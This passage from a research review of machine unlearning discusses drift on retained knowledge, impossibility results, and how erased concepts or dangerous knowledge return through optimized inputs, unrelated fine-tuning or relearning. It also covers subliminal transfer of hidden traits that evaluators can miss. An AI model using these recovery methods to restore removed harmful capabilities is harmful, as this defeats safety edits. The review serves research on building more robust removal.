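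Overlap in wording also affects which answers change. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that removing a person or other named entity did the most damage to questions with the same sentence structure as those about the removed entity. For example, forgetting when the historian Benedetto Varchi was born can affect the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?" (Bushipaka and colleagues, 2025, *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*).

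Drift can also go unnoticed because nobody checks the inputs where it occurs. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had unlearned dangerous knowledge by asking them harmless MMLU questions next to text about the removed subject.

| Method | Question alone | Related content inserted | After a dangerous question | After a harmful-sounding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4% | 51.5% | 29.4% | 50.0% |
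| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% | 42.2% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 55.7% | 43.0% | 56.2% |

RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU. Neither method appears to harm a model's answers to ordinary questions, but accuracy on those questions falls almost to chance when a dangerous question comes first. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but answered "This is a saaaa" when a preface mentioned biosecurity.

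In other cases the target contains an unwanted change, so a student that matches it perfectly still drifts. For instance, Unilogit's targets make "on" as unlikely as "June" in a forgotten birth date. Even retain text can cause this problem. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of NPO that also trained the model on correct answers to retain questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 28 to 76 percent, but accuracy on new questions about equally close topics fell from 36 to 21 percent. The model had learned the supplied answers without preserving related knowledge. JensUn, which matches the frozen model's predictions on retain questions, left both scores nearly unchanged. The two methods also use different forget losses, so this isn't a clean comparison of retain losses.

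### What a frozen model can supply

*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) protects other behavior with a common loss, the KL divergence between the frozen model's predictions and the student's on retain text. This loss doesn't require anyone to write or check answers. If the frozen model gives the wrong date for a battle, the student should keep giving that date, because correcting it isn't part of the removal. Ling and colleagues also use the frozen model to measure drift without labels, by comparing its logits for the four choices in multiple-choice questions with the student's.

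This protection takes effect only after the student has started to drift. The student begins as a copy of the frozen model, so the protective loss and its gradient are both zero at first, while the forget loss already has a large gradient.

Someone also has to choose the prompts, and the frozen model's predictions don't show where the unwanted concept ends. Suppose a model should forget the Challenger disaster of 1986. The frozen model can predict when the space shuttle Challenger first flew and how many seconds after liftoff it broke apart, but those predictions don't show that the first fact should be kept and that the second is part of the disaster. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the retain set defines what the model will actually forget.

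Choosing the forget text raises the same difficulty. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from reciting 50 chosen songs and books. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" also appear in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review, so a search for them finds more than lyric pages. When the forget text came from one such search, the number of passages that six models could recite fell by an average of 21 percent for the chosen works and 23 percent for the works they were supposed to keep. Using the exact test passages as forget text nearly eliminated recitation of the chosen works, but still suppressed many others.

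### Comparing protective measures

Retain text works better when it is close to what the model should forget. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) kept the forget text and the loss fixed and replaced retain text about neighboring subjects with Wikipedia text. The score on neighboring subjects fell slightly, from 0.584 to 0.564 with ordinary training on the retain text and from 0.616 to 0.603 with a KL loss. Chang and Lee found that retain questions with the same sentence structure as the forget questions protected other kinds of questions about as well as, or better than, alternative retain sets.

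According to *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, matching the frozen model often works better than training on correct answers. But matching more of the frozen model's prediction isn't always better. DUET's loss on retain questions covers only the most likely tokens. When Zhong and colleagues replaced it with KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, the trained model kept less general ability and forgot no more of what it was meant to forget.

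The model can also write the protective prompts itself, so nobody has to collect text. Kumari and colleagues do this when they keep training on generated pictures of ordinary cats. The earlier comparisons of self-written and outside text concern forget text, so they don't show how well self-written retain text protects. Self-written retain text is also unlikely to cover rare facts. If a fact comes up in one of every 100,000 texts the model writes, 1,000 texts have only about a 1 percent chance of including it. SHRED needs no extra prompts because it leaves some positions in the forget text untouched, but these protect only what already appears in that text.

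Restricting which weights can change has mixed results. ELM's small adapter preserved far more general knowledge than training all the weights in the same layers, while SHRED lost more general performance with an adapter than without one. A more selective approach restricts the direction of each update. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) tests PCGrad, which removes the part of the forget update that would raise the retain loss. If the retain loss falls in the direction (1, 0) and the forget update is (−0.6, 0.8), only (0, 0.8) remains. On dangerous biology, a model trained with SimNPO and retain text kept 44.6 percent of its original MMLU performance. PCGrad raised this to 94.0 percent, and the paper's own method, SAGO, to 96.0 percent, with comparable forgetting. Both methods still need retain text to compute the retain direction.

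Penalizing the distance between the student's weights and those of the frozen model requires no prompts, but it doesn't always preserve related behavior. In the two-weight example, even the smallest weight change lowered the related output by 0.8. *Opt-Out* (2024), which uses such a penalty, also built a dataset with 90,954 retain examples for removing knowledge of 20 people and other entities.

To remove unwanted knowledge, RA² pulls each of the model's internal states toward a weighted average of the nearest states from retain text, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. RA² also uses a loss that keeps a higher layer close to the frozen model on retain text. This fits the smaller accuracy drops in the table above, although accuracy after a dangerous question still fell by almost 14 points.

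### Why the model and the forget text aren't enough

Many researchers consider removal successful if the resulting model matches one retrained without the examples to be deleted. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that a method can't always achieve this if it is given only the trained model and those examples.

The paper's simplest example is a classifier that learns a cutoff on a line from −10 to 10, placing it halfway between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. Suppose datasets A and B each have a negative example at −10 and a positive example at −9. A has a second positive example at −9, while B has its second at 10. Both datasets give a cutoff of −9.5.

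Now someone asks to delete one positive example at −9. Retraining on the rest of A still gives a cutoff of −9.5, because the other copy remains, while retraining on the rest of B gives 0. The removal method receives the same cutoff and the same deleted example in both cases, so it cannot determine which result is correct. Any cutoff it returns is off by at least 4.75 for one of the datasets.

Making the removal method random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose N datasets produce the same model, but deleting the same examples from each should lead to N clearly different models. The method has the same distribution of outputs in all N cases, so for at least one of them, the probability of a correct result is at most 1/N. The main theorem uses this to show that the mismatch with retraining, on a logarithmic scale, is at least about log N. The mismatch grows further as the method becomes more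 reliable at leaving a model alone when there is nothing to delete. The theorem has to assume some of this reliability, because otherwise a method that always returned the same useless model would count as successful.

A model can avoid the bound by storing more about its training data. For one family of datasets, Radić and colleagues show that supporting exact deletion of up to m examples takes about m times as much information as the cutoff alone. If the cutoff carries 10 bits, supporting deletion of 10 examples takes about 100 bits. Large language models memorize a lot, but nobody has shown that a removal method could find and use the information it needs.

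The result matters less when the aim is to suppress a behavior. To match retraining, a method must estimate what the model would have predicted without the forget text, and the frozen model may not contain that information. When the aim is to remove only nudity, the frozen model already provides the predictions needed to keep everything else, but a person has to define what counts as nudity.

Suppressing unwanted behavior can conflict with matching a retrained model. In the image tests of *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), retrained classifiers still correctly labeled 38 and 63 percent of the images they were supposed to forget, because they could generalize from similar images. The paper's method reduced both figures to zero, which is better suppression but a worse match to retraining.

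### The order of training also matters

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that models trained on the same data can also respond differently to the same removal. Its theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget examples. The difference between their predictions eventually grows exponentially. For example, a difference that starts at 0.01 and grows by 10 percent per step exceeds 1 after 50 steps. The two models then can't both be close to one model retrained without the forget examples.

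Yu and colleagues also tested language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned in stages to follow instructions, answer questions about invented authors, solve math problems and refuse unsafe requests. Only the position of the refusal stage varied. They then used gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO to remove the refusals. For some models, the effect on math accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on when the model had learned the refusals. Models usually forgot the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the average log-probability of refusals fell by 2.9 when the model had learned them last and by 7.2 to 14.9 when it had learned them earlier.

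Another experiment removed one wording of an unsafe answer from six models trained on the same data in different orders. In four of them, another wording of the same answer remained likely. The results of a short test on one model may therefore not apply to another, even if both were trained on the same data.

These results don't cover methods that use retain text. The exponential growth also comes from gradient ascent, which has no end point. A fixed target would stop the growth, but the target would still reflect the frozen model's training history.

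### Testing more phrasings and more neighbors

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE to test both what a model should forget and what it should keep. It covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, with 25 facts to forget on each. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question mentions only "the disaster of January 1986", and the model never sees questions of this kind in training. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it.

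The retain questions range from other facts about the shuttle to distant topics that never appear in training. Some have the same form as a forget question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters. Others share a word with a forget question, such as "Challenger" in a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the ocean.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on the Challenger disaster. The narrow data contain only direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on retain answers, and PDU treats forgetting and retaining as a constrained optimization problem. The retain score is average accuracy on SUITE's retain questions.

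| Method | Narrow training, facts left on narrow test | Narrow training, facts left on SUITE | Narrow training, retain score | SUITE training, facts left on SUITE | SUITE training, retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 100% | 51.1% | | |
| GradDiff | 0% | 16% | 23.8% | 4% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 40.8% | 12% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 39.5% | 36% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
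| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 45.7% | 0% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 47.1% | 0% | 50.5% |

RMU removes more knowledge than NPO and PDU on the narrow test, but the ranking changes on the broader test, SUITE, where every fact is still recoverable. After narrow training with RMU, the model also wrote gibberish in response to ten harmless questions containing "Challenger". It gave normal-looking answers when the word was in lowercase, so it had apparently learned to react to the capitalized spelling.

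Better training data helped every method except RMU. GradDiff's retain score nearly doubled, and the model trained with NPO forgot far more. Removing the pairing between each retain question and a similar forget question raised the share of facts left after GradDiff from 4 to 40 percent.

Peleg and colleagues propose JensUn++. On retain questions, it trains the model to match the frozen model's predictions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL divergence. On forget questions, it trains the model to give a refusal based on its own response to questions about things that don't exist. About half the time, the refusal starts after part of the original answer, so the model also learns to stop midway. Without this step, 48 percent of the facts remained recoverable. JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss so that its gradient doesn't overwhelm the retain gradient.

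UNDIAL, which trains a model toward its own frozen predictions after subtracting from the memorized token's logit, did badly on the same topic. At one learning rate, all the facts remained recoverable and the retain score fell to 32.2 percent. At five times that rate, 68 percent remained recoverable and the retain score fell to 1.2 percent. Peleg and colleagues varied the learning rate and the weight of the retain loss but not the amount subtracted, so other settings might work better.

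Drift may be smaller in languages not used for unlearning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), knowledge that the model should keep sometimes declined in the language used for unlearning but changed little in others.

### Repeated removal requests

A deployed model may need several removals in sequence. If each student becomes the next frozen model, its drift becomes part of the next target. A method that preserves 97 percent of neighboring knowledge each time would preserve only 74 percent after ten removals. Keeping the original model as the reference avoids this accumulation, but its predictions can restore knowledge removed earlier if a retain prompt involves it.

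Peleg and colleagues removed SUITE's four topics from Llama 3.2 3B one after another. In the table, the closest facts are those the model should still know about the same person or thing, such as the shuttle's first flight.

| Method | Facts left | Gibberish on forget questions | Retain score | Closest facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 44.0% | 58.0% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 84.1% | 47.4% | 17.3% | 57.2% |
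| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 43.3% | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| PDU | 33% | 79.6% | 51.8% | 30.7% | 58.5% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 25.3% | 58.9% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 38.7% | 57.8% |

MMLU accuracy hardly changes for any method, even when accuracy on the facts closest to the removed ones falls by more than half. JensUn++ preserves more of those nearby facts than the other methods. After the fourth removal, none of the facts from the first three topics had returned, though 12 percent of those about Spears's conservatorship were still recoverable. Removing all four topics together preserved slightly more of what the model should keep, but left up to 10 percent of the targeted facts recoverable across the three models tested.

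These experiments used retain questions written for each topic, which may not be available when a new request arrives. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) instead used retain text from a related subject to test four successive requests. With most existing methods, accuracy on what the model should keep fell by about 15 percentage points. It fell less with the paper's own method, but the model still answered about 40 percent of the questions it was supposed to forget.

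## Why removed behavior can return

A model can stop showing a behavior and still contain everything needed to produce it. The student can match its target on the training inputs by cutting the link between a name and a concept, while the concept stays in the weights.

Suppose one weight, a, connects the name "Van Gogh" to an internal feature for his style, and another weight, b, connects that feature to the picture. The name then contributes a × b to the prediction. Suppose a starts at 1 and b at 3, and the model is trained toward a neutral target that requires this contribution to be 0. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, here at −8, because each weight changes in proportion to the other. Training therefore ends with a at 0 and b at √8, or about 2.83. The name no longer has any effect, but the feature keeps 94 percent of its influence on the picture. Another input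 that activates the feature, such as a description of his brushwork, can still produce the style.

In this example, a subtracted target preserves the feature completely. With η = 1, the contribution should become −3, and training ends with a at −1 and b back at 3. The student still has to represent the style to steer away from it. The example shows only that the loss allows this outcome, since real networks have many more weights and many routes between a name and a picture.

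### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways that removing a concept could work. In avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model toward the concept, but the model could still draw it. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept under any input.

The tests used edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and covered ten objects and three artistic styles. Some involved searching for inputs that bring the erased concept back. Others gave the edited model an image that the original model had started, or added extra noise during generation so that the model explored more possible images. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

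| Method | Ordinary prompts | Optimized inputs | Image started by the original | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
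| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to produce more of the concept, then subtracts the copy's weight change from the original model. STEREO searches for inputs that make the concept return and trains the model against them.

All six methods look successful on ordinary prompts. Optimized inputs bring the concept back in about two thirds of ESD-x's images and a third of ESD-u's, which suggests that both methods mostly teach the model to avoid the concept. Gradient ascent resists these inputs much better but does more damage to unrelated concepts. It also doesn't remove the concept completely, since a second kind of input search raises the share of images showing it to 6.5 percent.

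The input search in the table comes from a technique for teaching a model new subjects from a few pictures, so an optimized input may itself supply part of the concept. The low rate for gradient ascent is also hard to interpret, because a model that draws everything worse will draw the erased concept worse too. A model trained without the concepts would help separate these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

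A model that resisted one test could still fail another. When the original model completed ten of the 50 denoising steps instead of five, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2 to 21.2 percent. Extra noise sometimes brought back a church that both input searches had failed to recover. Lu and colleagues also asked the models to fill in a missing part of a picture. The classifier recognized the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the results for every method, but it was given the whole picture, including the parts that were never missing, so those figures are weak evidence of what the models filled in.

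As the edits grew stronger, gradient ascent and the task vector tended to converge on one replacement for the erased concept, while ESD produced more varied images, like those the model makes with no prompt. This fits ESD's target, which is built around the no-prompt prediction, but Lu and colleagues caution that a method based on avoidance can also produce consistent replacements.

Avoidance can make it harder to add a second layer of protection. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) combined negative guidance with DUO, the method that trains on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. On 95 prompts designed to produce nudity, one DUO model produced safe images 71.6 percent of the time. Adding negative guidance with terms such as "nudity" left the rate unchanged because the model no longer responded to those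 words, so guidance had little to subtract.

Shin and colleagues then replaced the words with an artificial word learned from unsafe pictures, and the safe share rose to 98.9 percent. This stronger guidance also moved the images further from the original model's, lowering a similarity score from 0.74 to 0.63. A developer can steer away from a concept using the same kind of internal representation that an attacker uses to recover it. An artificial word learned from one DUO model worked on other DUO models and also made the original model produce unsafe images, which suggests that the representation survived training largely unchanged.

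### When fine-tuning on something else brings a concept back

People often fine-tune an image model to draw their own pet or product. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested whether this brings back a concept that was erased earlier (*Erased but Recoverable*, 2026). They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each edited model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog.

The experiments used three common fine-tuning methods: DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. The table shows how often ordinary prompts produced the erased concept, and it lists the results after fine-tuning in that order. Co-Erasing trains with pictures as well as words, and ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it removes the concept.

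| Method | Gun, before | Gun, after | Nudity, before | Nudity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24 / 6 / 10% | 44% | 50 / 57 / 34% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 8% | 10 / 10 / 14% | 28% | 54 / 53 / 58% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14 / 14 / 10% | 2% | 30 / 25 / 17% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8 / 4 / 8% | 12% | 14 / 14 / 12% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6 / 2 / 2% | 2% | 6 / 4 / 2% |

Fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog can't teach a model to draw guns, so the ability must have remained in the weights. A low rate of unwanted images before fine-tuning didn't predict a low rate afterward. Co-Erasing almost eliminated nudity at first, but nudity returned in 30 percent of the tests after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, and in 77 percent when the prompts were optimized to bring it back. In the ESD model, however, nudity became less common after fine-tuning with Custom Diffusion. Van Gogh's style also returned less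 often, with its rate under ESD rising from 2 percent to between 6 and 10 percent.

Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, keeps ESD's subtracted target but restricts which weights can change. Each attention layer has several parts, called heads, that process their input separately. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on five unrelated subjects and measured how much each head's output changed in direction and size. When they fine-tuned an erased model, the heads that had changed least in this test tended to produce outputs close to the original model's again. A removal that depends on changing these heads may therefore be easy to undo.

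SHACE keeps the 30 most stable heads fixed and removes the concept by changing other parts of the model. It also trains on mixtures of prompts and on 200 pictures of the concept generated by the original model. When no heads were fixed, the gun rate rose from 0 to 34 percent after DreamBooth, compared with 6 percent for the full method.

The explanation based on stability has weaker support than the method itself. Fixing either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads gave a rate of 4 percent after DreamBooth. Choosing stable heads mattered more for optimized prompts, where the rate was 16 percent, compared with 42 percent for random heads and 38 percent for the least stable. But much of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10, 34 and 28 percent. The results may mainly show that it helps to limit where the removal happens.

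Adding fixed heads to ordinary ESD reduced the rate at which it generated guns after DreamBooth fine-tuning from 24 to 10 percent. The rate on optimized prompts fell only from 51 to 45 percent. Li and colleagues also warn that SHACE offers no guarantee when someone fine-tunes directly on the erased concept.

### Relearning in language models

Tests on language models usually focus on this harder case. Researchers fine-tune the edited model on a little text about the removed subject and measure how much knowledge returns. Some of the gain would occur even in a model that had never seen the subject, because it would learn from the new text.

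Hu and colleagues tested whether removed knowledge returns after SHRED, which lowers the probability of the least predictable tokens in the text to be forgotten. They fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 TOFU questions it was supposed to forget. For comparison, they did the same with a model retrained without the text to be forgotten. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average probability of the correct answers rose by 0.05 in the retrained model, 0.15 after SHRED, 0.47 after NPO and 0.67 after RMU.

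SHRED gained 0.10 more than the retrained model, which suggests that some knowledge remained, but far less than with NPO or RMU. The paper describes NPO and RMU as near zero before relearning, but they score 0.29 and 0.82 in its main results. The relearning test presumably used differently trained versions, so its results don't describe the models in the main comparison.

Some of the returning behavior may come from the token embeddings, which many removal methods leave unchanged. Suslik and colleagues edit these embeddings with EMBER, which needs outside text (300 sentences about the subject and 300 neutral ones) and doesn't train a student to match a target.

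EMBER approximates each token's embedding as a sum of a few shared directions. For Harry Potter, one direction might appear in "Hogwarts", "wand" and "Harry". The method selects directions that are much stronger in tokens found only in the subject's text, has a language model check that they fit the subject, and subtracts them from those tokens' embeddings. On Llama 3.1 8B, it changed at most 174 tokens per subject, or about 0.14 percent of the vocabulary.

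The experiments covered 18 subjects, including World War II and cannabis, and combined EMBER with RMU, CRISP and SNMF. CRISP trains the model to suppress features linked to the subject, and SNMF removes such features directly from the weights. The table gives accuracy on four-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 percent.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Subject, after removal | Subject, after relearning | Similar subjects, after removal |
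|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | | 92.4% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% |

RMU looks equally successful with and without EMBER until the model relearns the subject. Accuracy then rises by about 47 points without EMBER and by 25 points with EMBER, which also changes the embeddings. With SNMF and EMBER, it rises by only 6 points. The test doesn't include a model that never trained on the subject, so some of the accuracy after relearning may come from the relearning text rather than from old knowledge.

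The direction of the edit matters as well as its size. EMBER alone lowered accuracy on the removed subject to 45.8 percent, while similarly sized random changes to the same tokens left it at 76.9 percent. Some edited words became harder for the model to use in other contexts. After Valentine's Day was removed, the model responded to a request for a "romantic" movie with repetitive nonsense, although it could still describe the scent of a rose. The sentences came from English Wikipedia, so knowledge the model reaches through words in other languages may remain.

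### The edit can reveal its target

Even a thorough removal may reveal what someone wanted to hide. For example, a company might erase several people from an image model at their request. Anyone with the original model can already generate pictures of them, but shouldn't be able to find out who asked to be erased.

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be possible to identify a removed concept from the model's weights. A training step on a simple layer changes its weights in proportion to the input it received. Training on "church" therefore tends to change the weights most along the directions the model uses to represent churches. The paper's method, TRACER, compares the original and edited weights and looks for the words that best account for the difference. It requires no generated pictures and no information about which removal method someone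 used.

When ESD had erased one or three objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER identified the exact set every time. With five erased objects, it did so 94 percent of the time. Given a list of 1,000 candidates and the number of erased objects, it found every erased object. Comparing pictures from the original and edited models found 82 percent of the erased objects when there was one and 16 percent when there were five, probably because removing an object also changes related concepts.

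TRACER needs both sets of weights, so it doesn't work on a model that people can use only through a website. It identifies which concept someone targeted but doesn't measure how much of it remains.

### What a teacher can pass on

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that don't appear to be in the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a language model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone, and the copy became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal.

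A short calculation suggests why shared starting weights could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ that gives the teacher a trait. For an unrelated input, let g be the direction in weight space that raises the output fastest. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · Δ, so a small training step toward the teacher changes the student's weights by

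k (g · Δ) g

where k is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

k (g · Δ)²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student partly toward the teacher's trait, or at worst leaves it unaffected. For example, if Δ is (1, 0) and g is (0.6, 0.8), matching the teacher's output changes the student's weights by (0.36, 0.48). The student gains 36 percent of the trait from an input that has nothing to do with it. In a network with different starting weights, the same input would depend on the weights in a different way, so this overlap would have no reason to occur.

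The calculation covers only small changes and gives no minimum size for the effect. Also, the trait in Cloud and colleagues' experiment came from a prompt rather than a change in weights, so the argument applies there only if some small weight change would have had a similar effect.

The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different animals and adapter sizes in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent at rank 32, but was only 10.3 percent at rank 512. They found no effect at any rank for some animals or for Llama 3.1.

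The rate also depended on the surrounding text. It was 50.4 percent with the system prompt used in training, which identified the model as Qwen, and 12.9 percent without a system prompt. Switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Evaluators can therefore miss a hidden trait if they use a different system prompt from the one used in training.

A student that starts as a copy of the frozen model learns nothing from it at first, because Δ is zero. Once the student begins to lose the unwanted behavior, training it to match the frozen model on retain text pulls its weights partly back toward their original values. By the same calculation, this could restore some of the unwanted behavior even if the retain text never mentions it. The forget loss opposes this pull, but only on the inputs it covers.

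Nief and colleagues didn't study removal, so this is a prediction. Their results suggest that the risk is greatest for methods that train small adapters, as ELM does. The results are also a reason to be careful with teachers that follow a special prompt. A prompt written to encourage refusals may produce other traits, which the student could learn from answers that look harmless.

### Teaching a student without the old weights

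If removed behavior remains in the starting weights, a student model that starts with new weights should avoid the problem. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and another only on English, then used the English-only model as an ideal teacher for removing Korean.

Two students learned to match this teacher's predictions on both languages. One started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the students on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the other learned it at about the same rate as the English-only teacher. An experiment that removed multiplication and division from an arithmetic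 model gave the same result.

This is the clearest evidence that matching a target doesn't delete what produces a behavior. The targets came from a model that had never learned Korean, so they were as good as possible, and the student matched them on the text it was supposed to forget. A better formula for the target couldn't have solved the problem.

An ideal teacher is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers in which ordinary removal methods had suppressed the unwanted ability. A student that started from random weights again relearned the ability much more slowly than its teacher, but its resistance depended on how good the teacher was. In the arithmetic test, RMU left its teacher with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on the removed operations. MaxEnt, which makes predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible, left its teacher with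 80 and 1.3 percent. Students of the RMU teacher resisted relearning less well than students of the MaxEnt teacher.

Training from random weights costs about as much as building the model again. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, reduces this cost by damaging the suppressed model's weights instead of discarding them:

new weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + αβ · random noise

At α = 0 the weights don't change, and at α = 1 none of the old weights remain. β sets the size of the noise and mattered less than α. The damaged copy then learns to match the suppressed model until it recovers at least 95 percent of its performance on what it should keep, or has gone through the training data once. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training.

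At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Only 0.01 percent of the original training data had to be labeled as material to forget or keep. But the student also needs a large amount of unlabeled training text, so UNDO loses much of the saving in data and computation that makes self-distillation attractive.

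The results were weaker on a larger model. Lee and colleagues used UNDO with α = 0.25 to remove dangerous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, distilling the model on text equal to only 0.015 percent of the original training data. This slowed relearning, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88 percent lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between removal and general ability. The researchers suspect that longer training would help. UNDO makes most sense for developers who already plan to train a smaller or faster model from an existing one, because they can suppress the unwanted ability first with little extra compute.

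### What each kind of evidence can establish

Testing with ordinary prompts measures how often a behavior appears in ordinary use. If none of 500 images shows the concept, the true rate for similar prompts is probably below 0.6 percent. This may be enough for preventing accidents, but it doesn't show whether someone who deliberately looks for the concept can find it.

A successful recovery is stronger evidence, provided that the test didn't supply what was recovered. For example, if a model can generate guns again after being fine-tuned on dogs, the fine-tuning didn't teach it about guns. Optimized inputs, partly finished images and relearning text may supply some of the removed material, so researchers need to run the same test on a model that never learned it. If the model being tested recovers more than that model produces, the difference is evidence of what the removal left behind.

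A failed attempt to recover the removed behavior rules out only the methods tried, at the level of effort used. Training a student from new weights gives a reason to expect removal that doesn't depend on the choice of attack, but the student can still learn whatever the teacher's predictions reveal.
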